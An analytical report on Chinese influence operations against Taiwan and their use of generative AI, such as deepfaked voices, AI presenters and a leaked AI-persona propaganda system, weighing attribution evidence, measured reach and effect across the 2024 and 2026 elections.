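# Chinese AI-enabled disinformation against Taiwan and Taiwan's countermeasures

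## Who runs these operations, how are they traced to China, and what does AI add?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off the coast of China. The Chinese Civil War split Taiwan from the mainland in 1949. The government of the People's Republic of China (PRC), usually called "Beijing", claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Ferenczy and Lau's *From Taipei to Brussels* describes years of Chinese campaigns that aim to lower resistance to unification and weaken Taiwan's democracy, and that intensify around elections. These campaigns are influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape what a foreign public believes or does. They include disinformation, which is deliberately spread false or misleading content, but they can also use true or merely slanted material. Since 2023, researchers have also found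 these operations using generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request.

Two parties dominate Taiwanese politics. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has won the last three presidential elections, though it lost its parliamentary majority in 2024. It opposes unification, and Beijing calls President Lai Ching-te a separatist and refuses to deal with his government. The Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, wants closer ties with China, and its leader, Cheng Li-wun, met Xi Jinping in Beijing in April 2026. In the local elections of 28 November 2026, the KMT held Taipei but lost the key city of Taichung (Chew, 2026, *DPP's Puma Shen fails to win Taipei, but makes waves*). Most of the operations that researchers have documented attack the DPP, so a finding of Chinese interference nearly always also helps one side in domestic politics.

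Facebook accounted for nearly 70% of the disputed messages that the National Security Bureau (NSB), Taiwan's main intelligence agency, logged in the first nine months of 2026, according to the broadcaster 三立新聞網's *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警* (2026). The share on Threads, a text-based app from Facebook's owner Meta, doubled. YouTube and TikTok carry much of the video. Platform shares depend partly on where investigators can look, and LINE, Taiwan's most popular messaging app, is harder to study. Billion Lee, co-founder of the fact-checking project Cofacts, pointed out in the International Forum for Democratic Studies' *Forum Q&A* (2024) that Taiwanese people often talk in closed chatrooms, which outsiders struggle to monitor.

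### From official media to local voices

The NSB told lawmakers in October 2026 that Beijing tends to create a narrative through official media, which "online troll armies" and public relations firms then amplify. The bureau named content farms, AI-generated videos, fake accounts and floods of comments as the tools used (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*). A content farm is a website or group of pages that mass-produces cheap articles or videos, mostly for traffic and sometimes for political ends.

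Farms and fan pages first build an audience with subjects other than politics. In *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026), Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, said that China-based farms may cover topics such as health on normal days and then "suddenly talk about Chinese narratives when needed". He saw this shift before the 2022 and 2024 elections. Another political scientist, Chen Fang-yu, described pages for sports or film fans that appear about six months before a vote and slip in political posts as it approaches. A coordinated Facebook campaign reported in June 2026 fits this timing. In *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), a cybersecurity expert described it as a suspected test run for the November elections.

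Unofficial accounts may also reach more people than official ones. IORG, a Taipei-based research group, compared Chinese state-media videos on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, with TikTok videos that an account called Two Tea Eggs had made from the same footage, and found that the TikTok versions did better. But far more Taiwanese use TikTok than Douyin, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hiding the source from the effect of the platform.

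Puma Shen, then head of the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, named four components of these operations in Taipei Times (2020): China's foreign propaganda machine, young "cybernationalists", content farms and Taiwanese collaborators. Shen thought the farms and the collaborators were the most dangerous. The collaborators included borough wardens and internet celebrities, and Shen said most of them did it for money. Radio Free Asia's *Cross-strait shadows* (2025) describes one case, in which Chinese state media were paying a radio host named Chang, also the spokesperson for a party that wants immediate unification, to spread their narratives about Taiwanese politics.

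Party media can use many local voices without paying them. *China turns Taiwan's own voices against it in information war*, a Reuters investigation (Pomfret and Lee, 2026), used IORG's data on 1,076 Douyin accounts run by official Communist Party media. In the last quarter of 2025 those accounts posted about 560,000 videos, of which about 18,000 discussed Taiwan. IORG used facial-recognition software on the material, checked the results by hand, and found 57 Taiwanese figures in 2,730 clips. Of the 25 who appeared most often, 13 had KMT affiliations, two were senior officials of a small pro-unification party, and ten were influencers known for criticising the DPP. In October and November the number of videos with Taiwanese voices was more than double that of a year earlier. Some of the clips later reappeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, sometimes with their Chinese source hidden.

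Cheng, the KMT leader, appeared most often, in 460 videos. In one, Cheng accuses Lai of dragging Taiwan down "a road to death". The remark is real, and an opposition leader is entitled to make it. China's part was to select, edit and repeat such remarks. The KMT replied that Cheng's comments reflect a mainstream wish for peace, and that if mainland media use more Taiwanese voices, they are drawing on a diversity of opinion that already exists. This is a fair defence of what Cheng said, but it does not address China's amplification of it.

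Chinese claims sometimes reach Taiwan through Taiwanese speakers. A former Taiwanese army colonel, Lai Yueh-chien, claimed in a video from the Chinese state outlet China News Service that Chinese drones had entered Taiwan undetected during drills in December 2025. IORG traced the assertion that drones had approached the island to an account run by China's military. Taiwan's defence ministry denied the claim, but the video soon appeared on Facebook and YouTube, where it would have looked to Taiwanese users like a retired officer's opinion. IORG has also warned, in Lingua Sinica's *Chinese propaganda floods Taiwanese social media*, that Chinese campaigns borrow the rhetoric of Taiwan's opposition parties, which makes the two hard for users to tell apart. Investigators also have trouble distinguishing these campaigns from domestic opposition.

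### What the clues can prove

Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, given with a stated degree of confidence. Attributing an operation to the Chinese state means claiming that a set of accounts is coordinated, that the people running them are in China, and that those people work for the state. Most clues concern the coordination, and evidence of who the operators work for is rare.

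An account's location can help trace it to China. Before the 2026 local elections, Taiwanese officials flagged 2,400 Threads accounts to Meta. According to a government report described in AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), 74% listed China as their location, about 25% disclosed none and 1% listed Russia. A Chinese location is some evidence of a Chinese operation, because an operator posing as a Taiwanese voter has no reason to reveal it. A Taiwanese address is much weaker evidence that an account is local, since operators can fake one. *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a network originating in China that used proxy servers in Taiwan to look local, which Meta disrupted and wrote up in March 2026. Virtual private networks (VPNs) also disguise location, by routing traffic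 through a computer elsewhere and showing that computer's address. When reporters asked Taiwan's police in November 2026 whether election disinformation came from China, the deputy head of the National Police Agency, Kuo Shih-chieh, said it was hard to determine for this reason.

The report on the Threads accounts also sorted them into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numerical IDs, which suggests that someone created them in batches. This is good evidence of a common operator, or at least a common tool or account seller. It doesn't show the operators' nationality, and the officials assessed only that they were "in China or Russia".

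Language is an older clue. Mainland China writes simplified characters and Taiwan writes traditional ones, and automatic conversion can pick the wrong character when one simplified character stands for two traditional ones. For example, 发 may be 發 (to send out) or 髮 (hair). A post with the wrong one probably began as mainland text, but a Taiwanese page owner who copies mainland articles to earn advertising money would leave the same trace.

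Taiwanese security agencies said in November 2026 that content farms and Facebook pages with names such as "WeTalk" posted on the schedule of office workers, according to 三立新聞網's *北京介選又出招！設內容農場、臉書粉專 冒用台灣學者名義發文* (2026). The pages also ran columns under the names of dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars. The posting schedule suggests paid staff rather than enthusiasts, but it doesn't show whether they work in Beijing or Taipei, because the two cities share a time zone.

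Payment records come closest to identifying the client behind an operation. The network in Meta's March report spent about $15,000 on advertising, paid for in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. But normally only platforms, banks and prosecutors see such records, and the currency alone does not identify the client.

Investigators also compare new networks with known ones. DFRLab's *Anti-Taiwan influence operation shows shift in tactics* (2023), from a US group that studies online manipulation, likened its findings to a case that Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau had uncovered in 2021. The bureau could not conclusively attribute that case, but Shen judged it consistent with work that the Chinese Communist Party had outsourced. The signs included clumsy character conversion and links to content farms that publish in simplified Chinese. Some of the Facebook pages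 had operators in Cambodia, Hong Kong or mainland China, and some shared their names with influencers on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Because China's role in the 2021 case was probable but unproven, attributing the newer network to China by its resemblance to that case is also uncertain. DFRLab acknowledged that when operations are outsourced, researchers have to infer the perpetrator from similar tactics and political alignment.

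Political alignment is the weakest of these clues, since a KMT supporter may sincerely say the same things as Chinese state media. Doublethink Lab's monitoring project for the 2024 election looked for four things: false information about elections or current events, narratives that match Beijing's, data pointing to suspected PRC-linked actors, and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A post could easily meet the first two criteria with no foreigner involved, so attributing it to China depends on the other two.

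Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation. Its Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond when Reuters asked about the 2026 allegations.

### What AI changes

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people on the ground see AI's role. It draws on 55 interviews with 72 participants, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. In Taiwan, the researchers interviewed "defenders" (fact-checkers, journalists, officials, civic technologists and security specialists) from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, around the presidential election of 13 January. In India, in June 2024, they also interviewed "creators" such as influencers and political consultants. They interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so the study has first-hand testimony about why creators in India make this material, but only defenders' inferences about why China's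 operators do.

Defenders in both places had expected deepfakes, a word that usually covers any AI-made or AI-altered audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Daepp and colleagues use it only for derogatory material that hides its use of AI, and they found relatively few cases. They name three other types. A "soft fake" is promotional and obviously uses AI, such as a cloned voice of a candidate singing. An "auth fake" is promotional but hides its use of AI, as when a campaign dubs its own candidate's speech into another language without saying so. A "deep roast" is derogatory and obviously uses AI, such as a TikTok filter that let Taiwanese users wear the face of an angry presidential candidate.

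Taiwan's defenders worried more about what the study calls distortion, which means drowning out some narratives and making others look more widely held than they are. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which junk traffic overwhelms a website. After the English version of a government alert mistakenly reported a missile instead of a satellite, flurries of posts varied by AI appeared, aimed at shaping how the public understood the event. Together, such posts can make a view seem widely held without being convincing forgeries or even false, so fact-checkers have little to check.

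The study reports three practical gains for operators. The first is translation. Ethan Tu, founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, grew suspicious of accounts that were arguing on PTT, a Taiwanese forum, and in English in the United States at the same time. The second is that AI corrects the character mistakes that had long shown a text came from the mainland. The third is a change of format. Fact-checkers saw content farms move from text to video, which is harder to trace because most video platforms offer no reverse search. Most fact-checking groups were still publishing their corrections as articles.

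The third gain is that campaigns become harder to detect. Identical copied posts are easy to catch, but a language model can reword the same message hundreds of times. An Indian influencer gave the clearest testimony on this, saying that fact-checkers spot a paid campaign when its captions lack variety. The study also cites experiments in which people were more likely to mistake AI-varied posts than copied ones for a real social consensus. Photorealism added less, since ordinary editing could often fake a scene already.

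These interviews are nearly three years old, and the models have improved greatly since. For attribution, the most important change is probably that two of the clues above, bad conversion and repeated text, are fading. But AI leaves its own traces. Jao describes a post on a Chinese content farm that included part of its prompt, an instruction to rewrite an article in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but Wang's research team found it in the editing history. The line shows that the farm used AI and intended the article for Taiwanese readers, but not who ordered it.

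### Who produces the evidence

Nearly everyone who reports on these operations has a stake in the subject. Microsoft sells both AI and security products, and has published findings on the 2024 output of Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts linked to the Chinese state. *Generative Propaganda* has a lead author at Microsoft Research, and Tu of Taiwan AI Labs is a former Microsoft manager. Graphika, a US firm that sells network analysis, reported in Taipei Times (2023) that more than 800 Facebook profiles were spreading the videos of one persona, "Agitate Taiwan". Meta and OpenAI hold the best data, since Meta can see logins and payments and OpenAI can see what users typed into its models, but both choose what to publish about failures on their own services. When Taiwan flagged the Threads accounts in 2026, officials saw an election campaign, while Meta said that none had posted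 on election topics and most had no followers.

The NSB serves under a DPP president, and its headline totals include "disputed" items as well as false ones. Taiwan AI Labs uses its own AI tools to expose operations, so it has an interest in showing that the tools work. The Taiwan FactCheck Center has the narrower job of establishing whether a claim is true, which does not show where the claim came from. IORG gets some of its funding from the US and European governments.

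Shen co-founded Doublethink Lab and chaired it as late as 2023. He was also the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei in 2026 and a target of some of the AI-generated videos that officials attribute to China. A KMT supporter therefore has an understandable reason to want a second source, though none of this makes the lab's data wrong, and its work predates his candidacy by years. The lab's findings are most credible where others can inspect the accounts and posts behind them.

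### Reach and effect

Almost all the numbers in this field measure reach, meaning how many people saw or reacted to a piece of content, and many measure it poorly. They don't measure effect, meaning whether the content changed people's beliefs, trust or votes. Cheng's clips drew more than five million interactions on Douyin, but Douyin's audience is mainly in China, so most of those interactions presumably came from people with no vote in Taiwan. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) gives Doublethink Lab's figure of over 25 million views for posts from 100 accounts on Threads, an app that Taiwanese people do use. That number is large, but it may count one person many times, and it doesn't separate people who believed a post from those who already agreed with it or scrolled past.

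Polling offers little evidence that the information campaign has had a large effect on Taiwanese views of unification, the question Beijing cares about most. Pomfret and Lee cite a long-running survey by Taiwan's National Chengchi University that found no discernible shift in attitudes to independence or unification since 2024, roughly the period when the campaign intensified. Support for unification, soon or eventually, has stayed at around 7%.

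Stable survey results are weak evidence that the campaign failed, because opinion might have moved further from Beijing without it. The survey also asks about Taiwan's status, while one Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the operators want people to "grow disgusted with democracy" and stay at home on polling day. Measuring that effect would require comparing people who saw the material with similar people who did not.

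## What was AI used for in the 2024 presidential election, and how far did it spread?

Taiwan elected a president and a new parliament on 13 January 2024. Lai, then vice-president, ran for the DPP to succeed Tsai Ing-wen, who had reached the term limit. Hou Yu-ih ran for the KMT and Ko Wen-je for the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP). Terry Gou, founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, ran as an independent but withdrew in November 2023. In the documented cases, people used AI mainly to fake politicians' voices and to create presenters who read out scandal stories. AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2024.

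### Faked voices

On 16 August 2023, several Taiwanese newsrooms received an email with a 58-second recording, supposedly of Ko speaking at an internal TPP meeting. The voice claimed that people could collect NT$800 (about US$25) each for turning out to support Lai on a visit to the United States. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023) called it the first AI-faked audio seen before a Taiwanese election and noted its garbled sentences. The TPP denied that Ko had said any of it. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau tested the file with software from a US company, Reality Defender, and concluded that it was probably synthetic, though 404 Media's *Taiwan Claims Deepfake Audio Is Defaming a Presidential Candidate* treated the question as open.

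Nobody appears to have publicly attributed the recording. Chien reports in *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert* that prosecutors were still tracing the source before the vote and had not ruled out an "external force". The recording's reach is also unclear. The sender emailed the file to journalists instead of posting it, so most people who heard about it probably did so from reports of a suspected fake.

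Fakes of Lai appeared on obscure YouTube accounts. In November 2023, one account posted a video in which Lai seemed to praise a proposed joint KMT-TPP ticket. The maker had cut the negatives from his real remarks, so that "do not represent the mainstream view" became "do represent" it. Wei-Ping Li reported in *Seeing is not believing* (2023), written for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, that experts thought AI might have made or altered the voice. In a second fake, from 18 December, Lai seemed to call himself "immoral Lai" and list DPP scandals. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found that the account behind it had 25 subscribers, though Facebook pages shared the link.

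Investigators found out more about a third video, posted on 22 December, which claimed that Lai had once been an informant for political surveillance. According to a news report quoted on Cofacts, the Investigation Bureau said the video was AI-generated or deepfaked and traced the IP address of the account that posted it to mainland China. The bureau still said only that it could not rule out foreign forces.

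People may spread a fake for a different purpose than its maker intended. In December 2023, a TikTok video showed Xi Jinping urging Taiwanese people to cherish their right to vote. An account that regularly mocked Xi was among the first to post it and had labelled it as ridicule. Other users then added captions that turned it into an endorsement of KMT and TPP candidates. The motive behind some clips from November, in which Tsai seemed to promote cryptocurrency investments, is also unclear. The Japan Times (2023) reported that police considered them almost certainly a deepfake and potentially the work of Chinese agents. The clips used a term common in China but rare in Taiwan, but a fake investment pitch would also be consistent with ordinary fraud.

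In late December a video appeared to show Rob Wittman, a US congressman, endorsing Lai. Its maker had dubbed a 2022 television interview in which Wittman talked about Ukraine. The video probably started on a private TikTok account and then reached Reddit, Facebook and PTT. Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, pointed out that the voice was wrong and the lips sometimes didn't match, but that few people in Taiwan knew what Wittman sounded like. This made the fake harder to spot. It isn't clear who made the video. It could have been a Lai supporter who wanted the endorsement, or someone who wanted Lai to look like Washington's candidate.

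The most firmly attributed case came on election day, when audio clips on YouTube had Gou endorsing one of the remaining candidates, which he never did. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (April 2024) attributes the posts to Spamouflage, which Microsoft calls Storm-1376. A forged letter with the same endorsement had circulated a few days earlier, and fact-checkers and Gou's campaign had already rejected it. YouTube removed the clips before many people had seen them.

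Microsoft is less sure that AI made the audio. It calls the voice "likely" AI-generated because Gou made no such statement. That shows the recording is fake, but a human impersonator could also have made it.

Microsoft also wrote that this was the first election in which its threat analysts had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign vote, though they may have missed earlier cases. The AI content went beyond the Gou clips. In December, Spamouflage had posted AI-generated memes that accused Lai of embezzlement and counted down the days to removing the DPP from power. The memes used simplified characters, an odd choice for an audience in Taiwan. According to Microsoft, Spamouflage created the content in two of the AI campaigns the company tracked and amplified content made by others in several more.

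### "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen"

The largest campaign began with "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page book of about 100,000 words written under the pseudonym "Lin Leshu". It mixed facts with old rumours and accused Tsai of corruption and of gaining power through sex. Tsai was not a candidate, so the aim was presumably to damage the DPP. The book appeared in December 2023, and someone uploaded it to Zenodo, a public repository for research data. From 2 January, fake accounts flooded X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok with posts about it, and the operators sent well-known Chinese-language commentators links to it.

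The emailed book puzzled researchers at first. "Nobody's reading a spammy book that someone spammed into their email," said Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. They then saw that it served as a script. AI-generated presenters read short passages aloud and cited the book as if it were an authority. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, suggested that presenters made the text seem more authentic and suited people who would rather listen than read.

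Once the operators had a script, they could easily produce the videos with commercial software. They made some with CapCut, an editing app from TikTok's owner ByteDance. *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), from the Australian security think tank ASPI, also identified a talking-portrait tool from the US company D-ID, which required a paid subscription, and an app from the Chinese company Mobvoi. Doublethink Lab found more than 20 versions of the videos, including some in Cantonese. The Taiwan FactCheck Center tried ordinary online software and could make a good-quality AI video in under half an hour.

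ASPI counted at least 490 of these videos on YouTube between 4 and 10 January. Google's figure is higher. In *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, Butler (2024) reported thousands of videos and comments, and called the campaign the largest using generative AI that Google had seen from this network. Some presenters looked realistic at first glance and others were plainly cartoons. According to Taiwan AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024), most of the YouTube accounts were created between 5 and 8 January and had uploaded nothing else. Austin Wang exposed the network on the morning of 9 January, and YouTube closed the channels soon afterwards.

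Butler attributes the campaign to Dragonbridge, Google's name for Spamouflage, while ASPI, which has no access to Google's account data, judged the link likely. Some of the accounts attacking the DPP had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against Chinese dissidents. The document's remaining metadata also pointed to WPS, a word processor that few people use outside mainland China. Doublethink Lab found character-conversion mistakes in the book, which suggest Chinese involvement, but it could not identify the author. The evidence about who spread the videos is therefore much stronger than that about who wrote the book.

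Few people seem to have watched the videos. Google found practically no engagement from real users, which was normal for the network. Of the more than 57,000 Dragonbridge channels that YouTube disabled in 2023, 80% had no subscribers, and 30% of the videos it suspended had no views. The book had over 27,000 downloads, but those could include downloads by journalists, researchers and automated accounts, and few people who downloaded it probably read all 318 pages.

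But Google's viewing data cover only its own services. The Investigation Bureau found that Facebook pages, some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, boosted AI-generated videos and shared them in Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs. Members of these groups may be less wary of political material than people who follow politics, but it is hard to know how many watched without viewing figures from Facebook.

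In a similar video, an AI-generated host revived decade-old rumours that Lai had mistresses and had children with them. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found 101 accounts that posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had made their first post between September and December 2022, and almost none had published anything else, so someone had apparently prepared the accounts a year in advance.

### Counting troll accounts

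Taiwan AI Labs tried to measure all coordinated activity, whether or not the content was AI-made. It sorts accounts that act together into numbered "troll groups" on each platform, then compares their posts with the themes of Chinese state media. It described three patterns on Facebook: one account shares a post and others in its troll group comment on it, many accounts share the same item in a single Facebook group, or many accounts spread the same item across several Facebook groups.

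In the week from 30 December 2023 to 6 January 2024, the lab counted 3,495 troll accounts. They produced 41,733 of the 2,232,393 community items it analysed, or 1.87%, an average of about 12 items per account. A second analysis in the same report, covering fewer news events, found 35,895 troll comments among 1,488,050, or 2.4%, so the share depends partly on which discussions the lab includes.

Even a small overall share of troll comments can distort particular conversations. Troll groups wrote 20.9% of the comments on Tsai's Facebook page that week and 7% of those on Lai's, but less than 3% on Ko's or Hou's. Someone reading the comments on Tsai's page could have misjudged public opinion.

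The 1.87% does not measure China's share of the debate. The Facebook group that shared the most links mostly criticised the Chinese Communist Party, and some fake accounts promoted the government and the DPP after the government's satellite alert. One TikTok group mainly posted variations on "keep it up" to Ko, which real supporters also write, so the lab could have counted some sincere people as trolls. It could also have missed operators who varied their wording well. The figure also does not measure how much text was written by AI or how many people read the comments.

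Graphika's best-known finding before the election was a Facebook network that promoted "Agitate Taiwan". *Agitate the Debate*, its report on the network, reports no AI-generated content. The videos combined title cards with recycled news and talk-show footage. A few profiles used photos of real people with altered faces, but Graphika did not say that AI had altered them.

There was good evidence that the accounts were coordinated. Different profiles shared TikTok links with the same "web ID", which in Graphika's tests was unique to one user's browser session, so the same person had probably copied the links for several accounts. Some page names also misspelled Taiwanese slang, so the operators may not have been local. Graphika did not attribute the network to anyone. The content promoted the KMT, and Graphika noted that all three main parties had faced accusations of covert online campaigning.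 Some posts appeared at the top of Facebook searches for the candidates' names, but real users rarely engaged with them. YouTube removed the Agitate Taiwan account, while TikTok told NPR, in a report carried by KBIA (2023), that it had found no evidence the account was inauthentic.

### What reached a larger audience

Most false audio and video about the election was made without AI. In December 2023, Li found that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by putting real footage in a false context, were still the most common kind. One example was an old video alleging a rigged vote count, which people shared again with a slightly different claim.

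Videos alleging election fraud did much better than the AI presenters. Such campaigns had been small in earlier elections, but their volume surged around the January vote, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*. Some purported eyewitness accounts of tampering on YouTube and TikTok drew millions of views, though an unknown number came from outside Taiwan. A Taiwanese voter who distrusted the count could have made such a video as easily as a foreign operator.

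The presenter videos' limited reach probably wasn't due to their use of AI. In late 2023, ASPI found a separate China-based network of YouTube channels, with AI-generated voiceovers, that had attracted just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Its videos claimed, for example, that China was winning the technology war with the United States. The "Secret History" channels, by contrast, were days old and had no audience of their own, and YouTube soon closed them.

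Forged documents could also spread widely. In July 2023, Chinese state media amplified a Taiwanese newspaper's claim, based on dubious meeting minutes, that Taiwan was building a laboratory to make bioweapons for the United States. According to DFRLab's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024), the claim spread so widely that Taiwanese and US officials felt they had to deny it. Six days before the vote, an anonymous user of a hacking forum posted a fake DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate child. Inauthentic accounts mentioned the allegation nearly 20,000 times, including more than 13,000 times on the eve of the election, and the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on it. ASPI said those accounts were "likely" linked to a China-based network that Meta had identified in 2023, and considered this the more sophisticated of the two operations it studied. The newspaper report probably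 reached more voters than the 20,000 mentions, which mainly reflect the operators' effort.

### Did it change anything?

Lai won with just over 40% of the vote, and the DPP lost its majority in parliament. ASPI thought Chinese operations probably had minimal impact, and that dissatisfaction with domestic policy and the cost of living better explained the lost seats. That seems plausible, but the election result alone can't confirm it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation agreed that AI content played a minority role, but also said it had polarised voters, which is much harder to establish.

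In a section headed "AI surges (but fails to sway)", Microsoft judged that the impact of these campaigns' content "in swaying audiences remains low" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2024), but warned that China's experiments might prove effective later. Google reported low engagement with the "Secret History" videos, which supports Microsoft's judgment of low impact in their case.

The online campaign most clearly linked to events offline did not depend on AI. In late 2023, a plan to admit Indian migrant workers set off racist rumours on Taiwanese forums, including a claim that 100,000 would arrive at once. Chinese media and fake accounts amplified the anger, and in December a small protest took place in Taipei. The controversy began in Taiwan, and Ferenczy and Lau stressed that both the online anger and the protest are difficult to attribute to Chinese operators.

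Taiwan News quoted Jerry Yu, an analyst at Doublethink Lab, as saying China had upgraded its disinformation campaign for this election. Yu called December a turning point and said the operators had waited for conflict to emerge before releasing the false stories about Tsai. This timing makes the stories' influence hard to measure, because some voters would have been angry with the DPP anyway.

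## How did the operations change between 2024 and the local elections of November 2026?

The "Secret History" videos of January 2024 gave every viewer the same script. Documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, describe a more precise method, in which software profiles individual users and AI personas then approach them. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States, found the documents, and The New York Times reported on them in August 2025. Since then, investigators have found suspected Chinese operations against Taiwan with more AI content and larger audiences than in 2024, but they have not found this kind of individual targeting.

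### What GoLaxy was selling

GoLaxy began in 2010 as an offshoot of a research institute under the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. It publicly advertises itself as a firm that gathers data and analyses public sentiment. In the files, it claimed it could also reshape opinion on the Chinese government's behalf, according to the Times report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Its product for this was the "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro.

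The system first collects social media posts, which it uses to build profiles of users, including psychological ones. Lawfare, which interviewed the two researchers, reports that the posts amount to millions of data points a day. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) explains that AI personas then engage the users and adapt to each one. Two people could therefore hear the same claim from two apparent strangers, each wording it to suit the listener.

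Taiwan features heavily in the files. Doublethink Lab analysed all 399 pages. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) says the campaigns in the files were meant to fracture Taiwanese society. Goldstein and Benson say that GoLaxy went beyond planning and ran operations aimed at Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024.

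GoLaxy's relationship with the state is disputed. Benson, who was "very skeptical" of the files at first, told The Record that the company called itself a private enterprise but had nearly 1,000 employees and, according to the documents, ties to military and civilian intelligence. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that GoLaxy denies any affiliation with government agencies. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) lists GoLaxy among the for-profit firms that help the Communist Party influence opinion abroad, which a company can do without belonging to the state.

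The files are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and sell, but weaker evidence of what it could do, because a firm seeking government contracts has reason to exaggerate. To show that the system worked as described, investigators would need to find accounts giving different users different messages based on their profiles. Benson's team looked at suspicious accounts in Taiwan in late 2026 and found no evidence of this.

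### AI for routine work

The AI use that investigators have caught is more mundane. Austin Wang's team found a leftover prompt on a content farm. The farm had asked the model to rewrite an article while preserving historical accuracy, so at least in this case it wasn't asking for false content.

Other operations still seem to run largely by hand. The China-based network in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) posed as ordinary advertisers and used several Facebook pages to promote pro-Beijing narratives and criticise the DPP. According to Jao, it appears to have relied on manual coordination. Jao contrasts it with Chinese campaigns described by OpenAI, whose operators used language models to write content and plan strategy. Those campaigns, however, targeted Japan's prime minister and American policy debates.

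Simple scheduling software can also produce many posts quickly. On 15 June 2026, 163 Facebook pages published 383 posts with outdated news, such as "Presidential alerts suddenly went off" and notices of school closures in Kaohsiung. At one point, 14 pages carried the same post. The anonymous expert who found the pages told Focus Taiwan that a single system was probably posting from a fixed list of accounts, and that 154 of the pages had administrators overseas.

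The expert linked the pages to the Boundless Group, a company in Qinhuangdao, northern China, based on posting patterns, the administrators' locations and the way the pages steered traffic. According to the expert, Boundless has used AI to rewrite Chinese articles in a Taiwanese style. A government-backed Taiwanese institute and Reporters Without Borders have connected the company to earlier election operations. But the June posts needed no AI because they repeated old news.

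### Fake videos with an audience

Deepfakes of Taiwanese politicians multiplied after the presidential election. From October 2024, the Taiwan FactCheck Center saw large numbers of them on Douyin and TikTok, mostly real footage with a fake voice. After Chinese military drills that month, one showed Yu Pei-chen, a retired major general, apparently promising to surrender if Chinese troops landed. The lip movements looked unnatural, but such clips spread to Facebook and LINE, where some users quoted them as genuine. Yu said the fakes had begun in earnest after China put him on a list of "Taiwan independence" figures to be punished. Puma Shen was already a target too.

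The best-known videos of the 2026 campaign carry the watermark "noxparable" or come from accounts with that name. BBC Verify (the BBC's fact-checking team) and The Reporter (an independent Taiwanese outlet) investigated them together. They found that a China-linked network posted more than 500 fake videos about the DPP in a year, according to *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026). Since May 2025 the videos have drawn tens of millions of views, more than half of them in the four months before the vote.

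The main targets were Lai, Shen and Tsai. The most widely shared video put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) reports that Shen denied it and took legal action, and that fact-checkers confirmed the video was a deepfake. Other videos claimed that Lai held a US green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, which the president's office called completely untrue. The network also revived a rumour that Tsai's doctorate from the London School of Economics was fake, although the university had confirmed the degree in 2019.

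Some of the material makes no factual claim, so fact-checkers can do little about it. Videos showed Lai in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes, and Tsai dancing to pop music. Few viewers would mistake these for real footage, and they are closer to what Daepp and colleagues call a "deep roast". The network also presented some KMT candidates favourably, including Ko Chih-en, who was shown fighting Shen in a classroom in one invented scene.

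Several clues point to China. Some accounts that spread the videos had links to Borderless, a Chinese company that the NSB had previously accused of running information campaigns against Taiwan. Accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan used simplified characters and posted mainly during office hours, and most showed a location in mainland China or Hong Kong. This evidence makes a Chinese operation likely, but it concerns only the accounts that spread the videos. It doesn't show who made every video or whether Borderless had a government client. "Borderless" and "Boundless" could be translations of the same Chinese name, but neither the summary of the BBC investigation nor Focus Taiwan's report makes that connection.

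Taiwan's government also told Meta about some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most of them attacking DPP politicians and policies. Some of the videos accused Shen of bullying as a student, which Shen denies. According to an internal government report described by AsiaOne, the videos received 2.35 million interactions, including comments and shares. That is an average of about 1,100 per video, but a few popular videos may account for most of the total, and operators can add comments and shares from their own accounts. These videos may overlap with the "noxparable" videos, so adding the two totals could count some videos twice.

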